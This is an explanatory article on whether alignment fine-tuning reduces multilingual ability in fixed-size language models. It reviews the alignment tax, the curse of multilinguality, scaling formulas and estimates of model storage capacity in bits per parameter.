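# Does alignment fine-tuning compete with multilingual ability in fixed-size language models?

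## What would it mean for alignment and languages to compete?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers usually train it in two phases. In the first, it learns grammar and facts from an enormous body of writing in many languages. In the second, it learns to behave as an assistant, which means following instructions, answering in ways people like and declining harmful requests. The model does not grow between the two phases, so the fixed set of numbers that stores what it learned about languages must also store the assistant behaviour. Researchers have not settled whether this reduces the model's ability in languages other than English, or whether a larger model loses less.

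One example comes from Gemma 3, Google's family of openly available models. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested it on pairs of sentences that differ in one inflected word, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". They counted how often the model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. Before assistant training, the largest version got 99.2% of the English pairs right and 92.2% of the Hebrew pairs. After assistant training, its score was 3.0 percentage points lower in English and 7.9 points lower in Hebrew, which left it still close to perfect on English agreement but clearly worse at Hebrew agreement than before.

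### From raw text to assistant

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, a little at a time, to improve its predictions. The developer chooses how many there are before training starts. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 27 billion. Capacity is how much a model with a given number of parameters can store or compute.

A base model has only learned to predict text. It knows a good deal but is awkward to use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example with GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI. Given a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continues with three more requests for stories, also in French, presumably because the prompt looks like an item in a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, writes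 the story. Everything done to a model after the base stage is called post-training.

It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For InstructGPT, contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the model learned to reproduce them, from a set of about 13,000 prompts. Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. The language model then writes replies of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's team also subtracted a penalty, so that what training pushed up was

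score − β × log(probability of the reply now ÷ probability of the reply after SFT).

A reply therefore earned less the more its probability had risen above what the SFT model gave it, and β set how much less.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring loop. It takes a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, measured against an earlier copy of the model. Meta chose DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with SFT followed by DPO, and reports that on large models DPO needed less computing power than the reinforcement learning method OpenAI had used.

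Safety training uses the same methods and differs mostly in its data. The SFT examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and in the preference pairs the safe reply is the preferred one. Alignment fine-tuning covers the parts of post-training that teach a model to follow instructions, give preferred replies and refuse harmful requests. Many developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics or programming, which is post-training but not alignment.

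### Why most of the data is in English

OpenAI's data for InstructGPT was over 96% English. The prompts came mainly from customers trying out its models, and the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Developers seldom publish such figures, but Meta did for Llama 3. Its multilingual category makes up 3.01% of the SFT examples and 5.19% of the preference comparisons, while general English makes up 52.66% and 81.99%. Code, reasoning and exam-style questions account for nearly all the rest. Human annotators supplied only 2.4% of the multilingual SFT data. The remainder came from existing datasets, translated reasoning problems and the model's own best replies.

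The imbalance has lasted. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) still calls SFT datasets "overwhelmingly English-centric". Part of the reason is that some languages lack the data. *EstLLM* (2026), which describes an Estonian model, found no Estonian preference dataset and used an English one for DPO instead. There was some basis for this choice, since the same English dataset had worked about as well as its English-Finnish counterpart for Poro 2, a Finnish model.

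Safety data is even harder to get, for reasons listed in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). Recruiting native speakers who are willing to write harmful prompts is slow and expensive. Machine translation translates the words but doesn't add local references, such as extremist groups or slurs. Other language models often refuse to translate or invent harmful prompts because they have had safety training too.

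English-heavy data is a reason to test for losses in other languages, but it does not prove that they occur. Training in one language often improves another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that post-training in almost any language improved performance in all of them.

### The alignment tax

Such a loss is usually called an alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its original sense is broad. The entry *alignment tax* on the discussion forum LessWrong includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance, all relative to an unaligned system. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, separates these components in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The narrow sense that matters for languages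 is his "performance tax", in which the aligned model performs worse on a task than the base model. The tax is negative when alignment improves the score.

Two early papers made the term "alignment tax" common in work on language models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a long prompt of polite, helpful sample conversations lowered a model's scores at programming and at predicting the last word of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported a tax from RLHF itself. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the RLHF stage removed much of the loss, but scores on some tasks, including translation, stayed below GPT-3's.

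A loss in percentage points can mislead when languages start from different heights. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide it by what the base model had above chance:

normalized tax = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) ÷ (base accuracy − 50%).

In the Gemma case, this gives 3.0 ÷ 49.2, or about 6%, for English and 7.9 ÷ 42.2, or about 19%, for Hebrew. The measure is weak at the bottom of the scale. A drop from 52% to 51% could easily be noise, but it gives a normalized tax of 50%.

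### Displacement, drift and masking

The Hebrew figure shows that something happened. It does not show what, and the possible explanations call for different remedies.

Displacement is the most literal kind of competition. Under this explanation, the model was full or nearly full, and the new behaviour took up capacity that Hebrew needed. A precedent is the curse of multilinguality, in which a fixed-size model performs worse in each language when it has to learn more of them. If displacement is right, adding parameters will shrink the loss, but no change of data or method will remove it at the same size and level of safety. This second prediction is easier to refute than to confirm. If someone retrains the same base model on other data and reaches the same level of safety with its Hebrew intact, the model had room for both. A failed attempt wouldn't confirm the prediction, because another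 recipe might still succeed.

If drift is the cause, the model had room for both alignment and Hebrew, but training moved the parameters away from settings that Hebrew relied on. English-only examples don't penalize a change that improves English replies but damages Hebrew. The damage to Hebrew should then depend on how far training moves the model and on which data it uses. Research on forgetting in general gives this idea some support. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the model before and after training, which measures how much its output probabilities had changed on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage to reinforcement learning's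 use of the model's own current outputs as training data. SFT on similarly fresh outputs also caused much less forgetting. A shortage of room cannot explain why one method causes less forgetting than another when the models are the same size and have learned the new task equally well.

Under masking, the model keeps the ability, but its usual output no longer shows it. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. A test that scores French replies would record a loss in that case, even if the model's French were unchanged. Masking can also affect grammar scores, though less obviously. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that instruction tuning consistently lowered accuracy when it was measured from sentence probabilities, but that asking the model directly could bring out grammatical knowledge. After chat training, the probability of a standalone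 sentence may partly reflect how well it suits a dialogue. If an ability is only masked, another prompt or scoring method should recover it without further training. Failure to recover it is again weak evidence against masking, since the right prompt may not have been tried.

Displacement predicts that the loss from alignment will shrink in larger models, but other explanations can produce the same pattern. In a 2021 experiment by Askell and colleagues, a prompt made small models noticeably worse at programming, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved. A prompt changes no parameters, so it can't displace anything or cause drift. The loss was therefore due to masking, and it still disappeared in the larger models. These explanations can also act together, and each could account for part of those 7.9 points.

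### What a fair test has to hold fixed

For a decisive comparison, researchers would post-train one base model in several ways to the same level of alignment, then score every version in the same format on the same languages. To learn about the effect of size, they would repeat this with larger and smaller base models trained on the same pretraining data.

Without testing the base model, researchers can't tell whether alignment weakened a language or the model was already weak in it. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, make this objection to safety studies that score a single aligned model in many languages. If the model does badly in Thai, alignment may be to blame, or the model may never have been good at Thai. The choice of baseline also matters. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax from the model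 after supervised fine-tuning, so their figures exclude any damage from that step.

The same experiments show why models have to be compared at the same level of alignment. As RLHF raised the reward, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, and most remedies that reduced these losses also gave up some of the reward. A partly aligned model will therefore appear to have lost less ability than a fully aligned one. At equal reward, averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF preserved more ability than nearly all the other remedies, without adding any parameters. So at least some of the loss was not caused by limited capacity.

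The Gemma case fails the condition on scoring format. Chen and Jumelet scored the base model on bare sentences and the post-trained model on the same sentences inside its chat format, since that is how each normally runs. The choice is defensible, but the format may account for some of the Hebrew loss. The set of languages can shift an average just as easily. Chen and Jumelet's normalized tax leaves out languages in which the base model scores at or below chance, 12 of the 101 for Gemma 3. A study that dropped more or fewer of the weak languages would report a different overall tax from the same models.

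Besides size, a large and a small released model may differ in pretraining text, in how they split words into pieces, in chat format and in post-training recipe, which their makers rarely document in full. Among the largest models of the six families that Chen and Jumelet tested, TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, had the lowest normalized tax, at 1.4%, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, had the highest, at 30.9%. Chen and Jumelet do not conclude from this that small models fare better, and they note that isolating post-training would require applying different recipes to a fixed base model. Comparing a release with its own base model is better and can establish that a loss exists, but it shows the result of only one recipe. It cannot show whether another recipe would have avoided the loss, which is what distinguishes drift from displacement.

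Some recent studies come closer. Baiamonte and colleagues fine-tuned each of nine base models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on the same source datasets, once in English and once in a version covering five languages. They also included the official releases for reference. The two versions of the data differ in more than language, because the multilingual one also replaced replies from closed commercial models with new ones from openly licensed models. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) varies the language mixture of the refusal training and scores every variant on the same multilingual knowledge test. However, it starts from instruction-tuned models, so any ability in other languages lost during instruction tuning is already missing from the baseline.

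## Do languages compete for room in a fixed-size model?

Displacement can only happen in a model that is short of room. Most of the evidence on whether models run out of room comes from pretraining, where researchers can add languages without adding parameters and measure how the model's performance on the original languages changes.

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models of the same size to fill in hidden words, one on 7 languages and others on larger sets of up to 100. The main test was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised the scores, especially in low-resource languages. Adding more lowered them in every language, and average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages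 to 67.7% with 100. They described this as a trade-off between transfer, in which a new language can improve the others, and dilution, in which it leaves each of them a smaller part of the model. The curse is the decline that occurs when dilution outweighs transfer.

If dilution was the cause, a larger model should do better. Conneau and colleagues therefore widened the model as they added languages, from 768 numbers per word piece for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged behind, which they attributed to its vocabulary. All the models had the same 150,000 word pieces, so each language had fewer when there were 100. In a separate test that held the total number of parameters constant, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 pieces to 256,000 raised accuracy by 2.8%, even though the rest of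 the network had to shrink.

How much room a model has therefore depends on more than its parameter count. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) lists three places where a multilingual model might run short: the numbers that represent each word, the attention mechanism that relates a word to its context, and the vocabulary.

### Less room or less practice?

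When a model is trained on 100 languages in one run, each language gets a smaller share of the training. The model may then be worse at French only because it was trained on less French.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* by keeping the text in the target language fixed and adding text in ten other languages. They trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They also kept the target language's vocabulary the same, so worse word splitting could not explain a drop in performance. To make the results comparable, they converted each model's score into the amount of text a single-language model of the same size would have needed to reach it.

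Adding text in other languages helped low-resource languages, which had a million tokens (words or word pieces). At best, it helped as much as having 33% more text in the same language. It hurt high-resource languages, which had a billion tokens. For these, adding a billion tokens in other languages was like removing 88% of the target language's text in the smallest models and 63% in the largest, which had about 46 million parameters. The models still trained on all of the target language's text, so less training on that language cannot explain the loss.

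Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found further support for this in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, which tested models that read text as images and so have no vocabulary to divide among languages. They increased the number of training languages from 4 to 16, giving every language the same amount of text and the same number of passes over it. The 86-million-parameter model got worse on all five benchmarks in the original four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian). A 307-million-parameter model trained on all 16 languages beat every smaller model, including the one trained on only four.

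This recovery may not mean that adding languages does less harm in a larger model. Kesen and colleagues trained no four-language model at the larger size, so they could not measure how much the extra twelve languages reduced performance at that size. The larger model may have improved overall by more than the extra languages reduced its performance. The same caveat applies to Conneau's widened models. The figures from Chang and colleagues are better evidence that the loss shrinks with model size, because they compare each multilingual model with single-language models of the same size.

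### The price of another language

Those models were all small by current standards. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, went up to 8 billion parameters, starting from 10 million, in 774 training runs. The training data covered more than 400 languages, and they evaluated 48. For about 120 of the runs they built mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each, and used the results to fit a formula for how well a model predicts text in any one of its languages:

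L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. L∞ is the part that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, where N is the number of parameters and K the number of languages. The last term is the loss due to limited data, where D is the number of training tokens in the language being scored. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the data grows. With one language, K is 1 and the formula reduces to a standard one for single-language models.

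The exponents φ and ψ describe the effect of adding languages. More languages make the shortage of parameters worse if φ is above zero, and reduce how much of its own text each language needs, an effect called transfer, if ψ is below zero. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. With these values, quadrupling the number of languages while keeping model size and the amount of text per language fixed increases the size term by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%, and shrinks the data term by about 5%.

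Suppose a developer wants to serve four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them. To restore the size term, N^α has to grow as much as K^φ did, so the number of parameters must grow by a factor of 4^(φ/α), which is 1.4 with the fitted values. By the same reasoning, the text in each language changes by a factor of 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.69. Each language needs 32% less text, but there are four times as many languages, so the total grows by a factor of 2.74. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Longpre and colleagues show that restoring the two terms separately also uses the least compute, provided the original model made the best use of its compute.

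They call this a mild curse because the formula gives only 40% more parameters for four times the languages. If each language needed its own parameters, the model would need four times as many, so the languages share most of what the model learns. The compute still nearly quadruples, mainly because there is much more training text. In *ATLAS*, a blog post about the study, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) give 18% more parameters and 66% more text for twice as many languages.

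The exponents are averages, and some of the effect of language count in the formula may be due to the choice of languages. The four-language mixtures contain only major languages, such as German and Hindi, while the 50-language mixture also includes Guarani and Samoan. As the number of languages rises, so does the share that have little text or are unlike the rest.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse of multilinguality. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were always English, and spread the rest over 25 to 400 other languages. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them. When small languages got a larger share, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. Loss on the other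 languages also held steady in natural proportions when the researchers kept those languages' data fixed from one language count to the next.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In natural proportions, the last languages added have very little text, so going from 25 to 400 languages gives the model little more to learn. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each addition substantially increases what the model has to learn. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the curse of multilinguality to limited capacity and noisy text in small languages, not to the number of languages.

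### Which languages help each other

An average penalty also hides large differences between pairs of languages. To measure them, Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on two languages at once, half and half, and compared them with models trained on one. If the second language neither helps nor harms, the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens in total to become as good at the target language, since only half of them are in that language. The transfer score measures the departure from this:

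transfer score = (2d − tokens the bilingual model needs) ÷ d

Here d is 42 billion, the number of tokens the single-language model was trained on. A positive score means that the second language helped. Longpre and colleagues measured the scores for 80 language pairs directly and estimated the others from the results of training a multilingual model further on one language.

Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more often than any other language, but English text slows the learning of Chinese. Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language in the comparison. Over all pairs, how much language A helps B is almost unrelated to how much B helps A, although related languages in the same script tend to help each other about equally.

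Sharing a script made the largest difference. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. By the formula, these scores correspond to needing roughly 12% and 20% more text than with a neutral partner. Even languages that share a script interfere a little on average. In larger models, the scores of interfering pairs moved closer to zero, as expected if lack of room causes part of the interference.

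Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that similar grammar accounted for most of the benefit to low-resource languages that similarity could explain in their small models, while shared vocabulary added little. For high-resource languages, similar partners did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. Both studies rely on correlations, and languages that share a script often share grammar and vocabulary too, so neither can show which kind of similarity matters.

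In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues proposed a simpler hypothesis, that the loss for a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the training text. Longpre and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on mixtures not used for fitting, and it accounted for about 70% of the variation in loss. Their own formula, which gives specific partner languages their own weights, accounted for 82%, which suggests that the other languages in the mixture also have some effect.

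### Crowding in a very small model

The results above concern general text prediction. Alignment teaches a model a task, so it matters whether languages also compete when a model learns one narrow skill. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, tested this by training a model to correct informal spellings, such as changing "tmrw" to "tomorrow". The model had only 1.49 million parameters and started from random values. Rahbar trained it on every number of languages from one to twelve, in random combinations, for a total of 390 runs.

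The score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

error reduction = (accuracy − accuracy of changing nothing) ÷ (1 − accuracy of changing nothing)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does more harm than good scores below zero. Across the ten languages that the model could handle, the average score was 0.312 when each language was trained alone and 0.316 when it was trained with one other. The average then fell steadily to 0.191 with all twelve languages, 40% below the peak. English, which scored highest when trained alone, fell from 0.384 to 0.088.

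In the main experiment, each added language brought its own data. Rahbar repeated everything with the total amount of data capped, so twelve languages shared the amount one had before, and the fall was 52%. Rahbar concludes that the amount of data does not explain the decline, and the extra data in the main experiment did fail to prevent it. But the cap also leaves each language with much less text, which would lower performance on its own, so the 52% is not a cleaner measure of crowding than the 40%.

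Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate three possible causes. Each language may have fewer parameters to itself, it may get less training, or the languages' internal representations may interfere with one another. The published settings suggest that less training could be a large part of it. A run lasted at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. That is enough for a model trained on English alone to go over its roughly 35,000 training tokens nearly 60 times, but a model trained on all twelve languages could go over its 288,000 or so only about seven times. Kesen and colleagues enlarged their training batches to prevent this imbalance and still found a decline, so their experiment is stronger evidence of crowding, although the effect was smaller.

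The remaining two languages, Spanish and Italian, instead gained from sharing even a tiny model. The model made their text worse however many languages it learned, but most when it learned each one alone. Spanish scored −0.847 alone and −0.451 with eleven other languages. These two datasets contain the fewest words that need changing, about 550 and 920, so here too, sharing a model helped languages with very little data to learn from.

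### A proof that languages need little space

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* that one part of a model, its embedding space, does not have to get worse as languages are added. A model turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. In a good multilingual space, as they define it, concepts have the same pattern of nearer and farther neighbours in every language. A word also lies closer to its translations than to any word with another meaning, and no two points are too close for the model to tell apart.

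Their construction gives each point two parts, one for the concept and one for the language. "Dog" and its German translation "Hund" share the concept part and differ in the language part. All German points have the same language part, so it doesn't affect which German concepts are neighbours. Between languages, the language parts must differ enough to keep the points distinct, but not so much that "Hund" ends up closer to "cat" than to "dog". The number of language parts that meet both conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. About 7,000 languages, roughly all there are, fit into 30 extra dimensions, while Conneau's 7-language model had 768 dimensions.

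No other construction could avoid the logarithm, because the word for "dog" in each language must have its own point at some minimum distance from the others, and a space with a given number of dimensions can hold only a limited number of such points.

But the theorem counts only dimensions, and a model also needs parameters to map each word to the right point. It has to learn separately that German "Hund" and Swahili "mbwa" belong near "dog". Each new language adds thousands of these facts, along with its own word endings and word order, and the theorem counts none of them. The proof also assumes that all languages have the same concepts. Bafna and colleagues note that concepts found in only some languages would need more dimensions, and that the inner layers of text-generating models may have to meet other conditions.

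A proof that a good arrangement exists also doesn't mean that training will find it. Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of data and evaluation choices. In four of the eight, the embeddings got steadily worse as the number of languages grew. The combinations without this steady decline generally kept plenty of training text for the languages being evaluated.

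*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) shows how training can waste room. Howe and Wingate made artificial "languages" by encoding the same kind of English text with up to eight separate sets of codes, so that "apple" had a different code in each. The models could have learned English once and used it for every set, but they stored much of the same structure again for each one. The more sets there were, the higher the loss at which the models levelled off, at sizes from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. This increase in loss disappeared when training started with matching words already represented alike. The models therefore had enough room, but ordinary training from a random start did not lead them to share the structure across sets.

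They also varied what the second set of codes contained. English or Russian text made the model learn the original English less efficiently, but random noise did not, even though it took up just as much of the training data. This suggests that learnable structure, rather than the amount of data, uses up capacity.

### From pretraining to alignment

These experiments make displacement a real possibility. They show that models run short of room, most clearly when the models are small and have a lot of text to learn from. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether alignment uses up that room, because alignment differs from pretraining in relevant ways.

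In pretraining, all the languages usually stay in the mixture until the end. If a change to the parameters damages Swahili, training on the next batch of Swahili text can repair it. Under these conditions, adding English does surprisingly little harm. When Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English until it made up 60% of the total, performance in the other languages barely fell. Alignment has far less text in other languages to correct the damage, so parameter drift can weaken those languages even in a model with spare capacity.

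Foroutan and colleagues saw a temporary version of this when they introduced languages in stages. The loss on earlier languages rose each time new ones were added, then recovered as training continued on all of them. A lack of room can't explain an increase that disappears while the model is still learning more languages. A short alignment stage may end before any such recovery, and mostly English data may not produce one at all. This is an inference from pretraining runs, since Foroutan and colleagues did not study post-training.

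Alignment also always starts from a pretrained model, whereas Rahbar trained from random values. A pretrained model already contains an unknown amount of multilingual ability, so starting from one would have measured how that ability gets redistributed. Alignment can often draw on what the model already knows, such as how to write fluent English, and Howe and Wingate's result implies that material that adds little new structure should take up little room.

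The formula from Longpre and colleagues gives a rough sense of scale, though they fitted it to languages, not assistant behaviour. If alignment took as much room as one more language in a model that already has 50, the size term would grow by about 0.2%, and half a percent more parameters would make up for it. Average loss can hide damage to a narrow skill, so this estimate doesn't rule out a noticeable drop in Hebrew agreement. But it does mean displacement could cause large losses across many languages only if alignment took up far more room than a language does.

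## How much room could alignment training need?

One way to judge how much room alignment takes is to compare the amount of information, in bits, that a model can store with the amount that post-training data could add. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### Measuring storage with invented facts

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage because nobody knows how many bits it contains, and a model can predict much of it from general patterns without storing any particular sentence. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem by using a program to write short English biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model can only get these details right by storing them, and the number of options determines how many bits each detail contains.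 A university chosen from 300 contains log₂(300), or about 8.2 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 contains about 16. Each person's details total roughly 47 bits, not counting the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on up to 20 million of these people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

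A later estimate is higher. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns, and found that the models could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The type of model and task can matter more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and another family of transformers (the standard design for language models) and got about 0.78 bits per parameter.

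*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026), supports the 2-bit figure under much longer training, though only for very small models. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a whole set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. The width the model needed (how many numbers represent each word) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which on its own would suggest that the earlier figures are too low. But every person or place had its own entry in the model's embedding table, so the table grew along with the facts. For the largest set, of 49,920 facts, the table made up 99% of all parameters. When every parameter is counted, the six largest sets gave 2.04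 to 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off.

It also found that a narrower model was enough when some facts followed from others, as when A being B's sibling makes B a sibling of A. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so here too, training can make a model use more room than the facts require.

These models were all trained from scratch. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) instead fine-tuned a small pretrained model on random sequences and found that it memorized 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as a new model can hold. Pretraining had evidently not used up the model's ability to store new information, but the new material may have overwritten some of what the model had already learned.

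### A worked estimate

At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 16 billion bits. Suppose its developer uses 35,000 preference pairs. Each label marks which of two replies is better and so carries at most one bit, for a total of at most 35,000 bits, or about 0.0002% of capacity. The model might also memorise the replies themselves. If each reply has 300 tokens and each token carries one bit that the base model could not predict, the 70,000 replies add 21 million bits, or 0.13% of capacity.

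Supervised fine-tuning can bring in more. With a million replies of the same length,

1,000,000 replies × 300 tokens × 1 bit = 300 million bits,

or about 2% of capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter the share falls to 1%, and at 1 bit per parameter it rises to 4%.

The figure of one bit per token comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A model's total prediction loss on its first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits it would need to memorise that dataset, and the loss is usually around one bit per token. *LoRA Without Regret* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where a model learns roughly one bit per reply if its only feedback is one reward at the end. By that estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million replies, would have learned about 5.3 million bits.

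They tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, training an adapter with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the model. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind full training as training went on, while large ones kept up. So supervised fine-tuning needs more room than reinforcement learning, but on datasets of ordinary size it needs far less than the whole model.

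The 2% is probably too high, because it assumes that the model memorises every unpredictable detail of every reply. Developers usually go through fine-tuning data a few times, not a thousand. Tan and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on 2,000 addition problems for three passes. The model stored about 193 bits specific to those examples with supervised fine-tuning, or a tenth of a bit per example, and about 57 bits with reinforcement learning, at similar accuracy. It could already solve 77% of such problems, so it had little to learn. The researchers also planted random two-digit codes in the training data of another task. The model stored 92% of the codes' bits with supervised fine-tuning and none with reinforcement learning, because it rarely produced the right code and so was almost never rewarded for it.

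In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest computer program that could bring a base model up to a given score. The programs could add a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the best score they reached on a test of instruction following required a program of about 25 million bits, or 0.2% of what the model can store. A program of only 3,992 bits raised the same model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations.

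These program lengths are upper limits on what the behaviour requires. Training may add much more to the model than necessary, and following instructions is only one part of alignment.

### Are grammar and facts comparable?

The estimate measures capacity in facts, but alignment teaches habits, and Gemma 3's loss in Hebrew was in grammar. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a reason to treat facts differently from habits and grammar. Li tested models on obscure facts and found no sign that newer models recall more of them than older models of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly on general benchmarks. Li's explanation is that a fact such as a founding date has to be stored as it is, while skills and grammar follow rules, which better training can pack into fewer parameters.

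By this reasoning, a habit such as declining to help with weapons should take up fewer bits than the thousands of replies that teach it. But Hebrew agreement is also a set of rules and may take up little space, so even a small displacement could damage it badly if it fell there. Applying a rule also takes computation at every word. A model could have spare storage and still lack enough width or attention, which the study of lexical disambiguation lists among the bottlenecks. Counting stored facts would not reveal that shortage.

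### Is there any spare room?

A heavily trained model probably has no spare capacity for languages, even if alignment training needs only an estimated 2% of the total. Morris and colleagues point to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At one bit per token, that text contains more than 900 times what the model could memorise. In their experiments, models memorised their training text until they were full, then kept fewer specifics and learned more general patterns. New behaviour in a full model has to replace something already learned or share its structure, so alignment training could still displace existing abilities, but the 2% estimate limits how much.

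Any displacement could also be uneven. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on seven tokens of worthless text for every useful one. The models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, and did not quite recover even when the facts were seen 1,000 times. Competition may therefore most affect knowledge that appears rarely in training data, which includes most of what a model knows in a low-resource language. The comparison with alignment training is loose, because the worthless text was there from the start and far outweighed the useful text, whereas alignment data comes after pretraining and is tiny next to pretraining data.

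Heavily trained models are also easier to damage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that parameter changes of the same size caused more forgetting in models with longer pretraining. With more pretraining, one 1-billion-parameter model kept improving as a base model but performed worse after fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found a similar pattern when a finished model's parameters were rounded to save memory. Rounding did more harm to models trained on more data, and less harm to larger models trained on the same amount. Since rounding teaches the model nothing new, larger models can lose less even when no new behaviour needs room.

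### How many parameters does post-training change?

A small amount of new information can still alter a large part of a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each stage of post-training, ignoring differences of 0.00001 or less. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 68.5% to 96% of parameters unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

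Much of this difference seems to come from how closely the training data resembles the model's own output. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left about 90% of parameters unchanged, whereas DPO on data unlike the model's own output left about 7% unchanged.

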